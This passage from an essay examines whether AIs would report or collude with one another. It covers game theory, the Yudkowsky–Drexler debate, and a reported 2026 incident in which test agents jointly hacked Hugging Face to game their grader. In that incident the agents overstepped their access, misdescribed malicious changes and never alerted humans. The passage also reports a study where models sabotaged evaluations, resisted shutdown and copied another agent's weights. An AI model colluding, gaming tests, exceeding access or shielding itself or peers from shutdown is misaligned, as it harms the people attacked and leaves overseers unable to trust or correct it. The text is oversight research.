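Being able to read each other lets the AIs keep silent but doesn't force them to. Two programs that always report are also stable, because either would do worse if it alone kept silent. But both AIs prefer the 2 they each get from mutual silence to the −1 they each get from mutual reporting, so if they can agree on a rule, they have reason to choose silence.

The deal can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved a more general theorem, which implies that a weaker AI might always stay silent while a stronger one reported it up to three-sevenths of the time. At that upper limit, the weaker AI averages −1, the same as if both always reported, so it gains nothing by breaking the deal.

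Under the identical-program rule, one extra space in Birch's program would make Alder report. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls Tennenholtz's solution fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, and proposes a simple alternative. In the reporting game, Oesterheld's program would stay silent with some small probability and otherwise do whatever the other program would do against it. Two programs of this kind end up silent even if their texts differ. If the small probability is one in twenty, an AI that always reports averages −0.8 against such a program, so it would do much better by staying silent.

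Current AI models can't check each other like this, since not even their developers can look inside a model and read what rule it follows. But repeated interaction can have the same effect. Suppose each AI stays silent until the other reports it once, and reports every time after that. An AI that reports first gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in each later round. Staying silent is worthwhile if each round has at least a one in four chance of being followed by another.

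This complicates Brin's proposal to individuate AIs, because the lasting name that lets a court punish a dishonest AI also lets other AIs remember who informed on them. Two AIs that expected never to meet again would have less reason to protect each other.

This is also a problem for Goertzel and Pitt's hope that AGIs will inspect one another's minds. Mutual inspection may well work where most AGIs are honest, but when two AIs both have something to hide, it lets each confirm that the other will keep quiet.

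If Alder could read Birch but Birch couldn't read Alder, the deal would fail, because Birch couldn't check whether Alder meant to keep its side and would be safer reporting. Between AIs, one-way watching may therefore protect the public better than reciprocal transparency. But it leaves Alder unwatched, which Brin warns against, so people would need some way to watch Alder themselves.

### Yudkowsky and Drexler on collusion

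In an online exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently advanced AIs would find a way to cooperate against humans whatever game people designed for them. He said it is hubris to expect people to make twenty entities far smarter than themselves betray one another when all twenty can do better by cooperating.

The AIs would not need similar goals, because unless their goals were exact opposites, both sides would prefer some bargain to a fight. They could trust it without reading each other's code because each could predict how the others reason. People couldn't predict the AIs nearly as well, so they would be left out of the bargain.

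Another participant doubted that such an alliance would last. He argued that AIs that each wanted to remake the universe in their own way would be natural enemies, and that one might just as easily side with humans against another. The reply was that even such enemies would rather get rid of humans and toss a coin for the universe than risk having humans turn them both off. The coin toss would give each an even chance of getting everything, while fighting each other might leave both with nothing. That gives them a reason to bargain, but either might still break the bargain once it became strong enough to win alone.

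A third participant pointed out that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them. If twenty AIs were deceiving people and one told the truth, the honest one might be the only one to survive. That is a very large reward for reporting, but as in the game, it won't lead an AI to report if the others can see the betrayal coming.

Yudkowsky separately objected that AIs used to spy on one another would have to become good at thinking about minds and deception, which he regarded as the most dangerous subjects for an AI to be good at. He thought it safer, though still likely to end badly, to build a single AI that thought about one engineering problem and to shut down the work if it began thinking about minds at all. Brin's informers could hardly avoid thinking about minds, since exposing a fraud means working out what another AI is trying to do.

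Several years earlier, Drexler (2019) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that collusion is fragile among many diverse systems that share neither memory nor goals. He was writing about AIs that only answer questions, and he concluded that people could avoid collusion among them fairly easily. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence.

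Suppose an AI designs a bridge and a dozen other AIs, trained separately, look for flaws in the design. Each reviewer sees the drawings, gives its answer and remembers nothing afterwards. If the designer has hidden a flaw, it can't easily find out which reviewers would keep quiet about it, and it has nothing to offer them later. The reviewers get no benefit from a bridge that falls down. People could use this arrangement to get help from very capable AIs, including help with AI safety, without trusting any of them.

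In the exchange, Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He also thought Yudkowsky's talk of "entities" assumed too much, because a system can do a task at a superhuman level without being a mind that makes plans for the world. Yudkowsky allowed that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop somebody from building stronger ones soon afterwards. Drexler answered that people could use them to design and test defences, so that the stronger AIs would arrive in a world prepared for them.

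Having many AI reviewers makes a report more likely only if they decide independently. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting a flaw that the others would rather hide, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 67 percent with 20 reviewers and about 13 percent with 100. But if the 100 are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all make the same choice, and the chance that none reports the flaw could be as high as 98 percent.

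Drexler's argument also supports Brin's less than it seems to, because Drexler recommends almost the opposite kind of AI. Brin wants AIs to have lasting names and something to lose, while Drexler's reviewers are safe largely because they have neither. Brin's rewards work only on an AI that wants something, and such an AI can also want what a colluder offers.

One reader of the debate found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs, but agreed with Yudkowsky that two very capable AIs arguing before a human judge would probably collude. Alder's trial would be such a contest if Birch were the only AI able to explain the evidence to the court. Brin's proposal would work better if several unrelated AIs had the right to examine the evidence.

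### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face did

Nobody can yet test Yudkowsky's claim about AIs much smarter than people, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how some existing AIs behaved when they could watch one another. The fullest account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

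OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI, its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the intended weakness could not be exploited. Some stuck agents found a place to leave messages for others, and within a few hours more than 50 were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of them were trying to learn how the test was marked so they could cheat.

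The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did hold back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its unauthorized access. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (an attempt to trick a person), and the third dropped the idea. The investigators think the fourth agent probably took part in the attack.

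No agent alerted a human. A search of all the records found between three and six that considered doing so. Some decided it was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach a person but didn't look for a way. Some raised their concerns with the group instead. For example, one agent that saw a private key in a log asked the other agents to contain the problem.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, there would have been about a 5 percent chance that none did. The real rate in this situation was therefore probably below 1 in 400. This bound is rough because the agents were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent.

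The episode shows how the agents behaved when nobody had asked them to watch one another or offered them anything for reporting. It therefore did not test Brin's scheme, and it was not collusion in the strict sense. It suggests that the scheme would need an easy and obvious way for an AI to reach a person, because humans get no protection when an agent takes its complaint to the group it is complaining about.

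The agents' reasons for helping one another also differed from those in the reporting game. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that helped with their own tasks. Many shared discoveries that were no use to them. Some ruined their own chances on the test to run an experiment for the others, occasionally under heavy pressure from agents recruiting volunteers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the marking and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

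One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which may explain some of this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident. A reward for reporting might have little effect on an agent that had adopted the group's goal. Companies can change their training, though, and a trained habit may be easier to remove than a bargain between AIs that expect to gain from it.

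### Whether they were separate individuals

The agents looked surprisingly like separate individuals. They chose names, usually based on their tasks, and mostly kept those names. Each had its own memory and budget for the test. They handed out jobs and sometimes quarrelled, as when one complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed its work.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this, and they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

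But about 95 percent of the agents were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and the investigators suggest this may be because the same or similar AIs wrote and read them. When a new agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same task as the agent that had started the message board, the older agent passed on its notes and let the new one take over the research.

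The agents were therefore not individuals in Brin's sense. Their names lasted a few days at most, and nobody outside the group could use them to look up an agent's past conduct. They had no home that an inspector could visit and no future business to lose. Many were close to the end of their run, and some agreed to experiments that would end it early. Threatening such an agent with the loss of its name would achieve very little.

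A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it and others like it. Brin would probably approve, but that agent's run is over, and any benefit from its reputation would have to go to its underlying model, which also produced most of the agents that joined.

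### Models that judge other models

The investigation also tested whether one AI would report honestly on others. Most of the records were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without question.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had described the change as harmless. The AI reviewing the record did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI to look again, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved.

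Wijk and colleagues found no case of the reviewing AI lying, but they say they might have missed one. Still, the same model did most of the work of finding the misconduct described in their report, including some by instances of itself. Its answers were useful, though lenient, when people asked direct questions and checked some of them.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would deliberately protect other AI agents. According to Digit.fyi, the models worked as agents at a fictional company called OpenBrain. An agent had to either evaluate another agent's performance or manage the storage that held the other agent's weights, and nobody told it to protect the other agent.

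All eight models sometimes protected the other agent anyway. They put deliberate errors in their answers, interfered with shutdown, pretended to share their users' aims, or copied the other agent's weights elsewhere. The researchers reported rates of up to 99 percent, though Digit.fyi's report could be read as giving that figure for every model. Models protected cooperative agents more often than uncooperative ones, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another agent was present.

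In the reporting game, Alder and Birch each need some assurance that the other will also stay silent, but these models protected others without being told to and without any stated promise in return. The results also count against Drexler's hope that diversity will prevent collusion, because all eight models protected other models even though six companies had trained them separately. Companies train models on much of the same human writing, so models from different companies may be less diverse than they look.

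The reasons are uncertain. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) reports two explanations that don't involve friendship. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or they may have extended a rule against causing harm to the deletion of another AI. If the second is right, a company might fix the problem by telling its models explicitly that switching off an AI is not a harm they should prevent. Brin, who wants to grant AIs rights, might be uncomfortable with that instruction.

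A bank could test whether Birch would report Alder by planting the same 100 false charges in two sets of records, one that appears to come from Alder and one that appears to come from a human clerk. If Birch reported 90 of the clerk's charges but only 30 of Alder's, it would be covering for Alder. If it reported 30 of each, it would be bad at spotting the fraud, and the bank should add a different model. The test would work only if Birch couldn't tell the planted charges from real ones, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.
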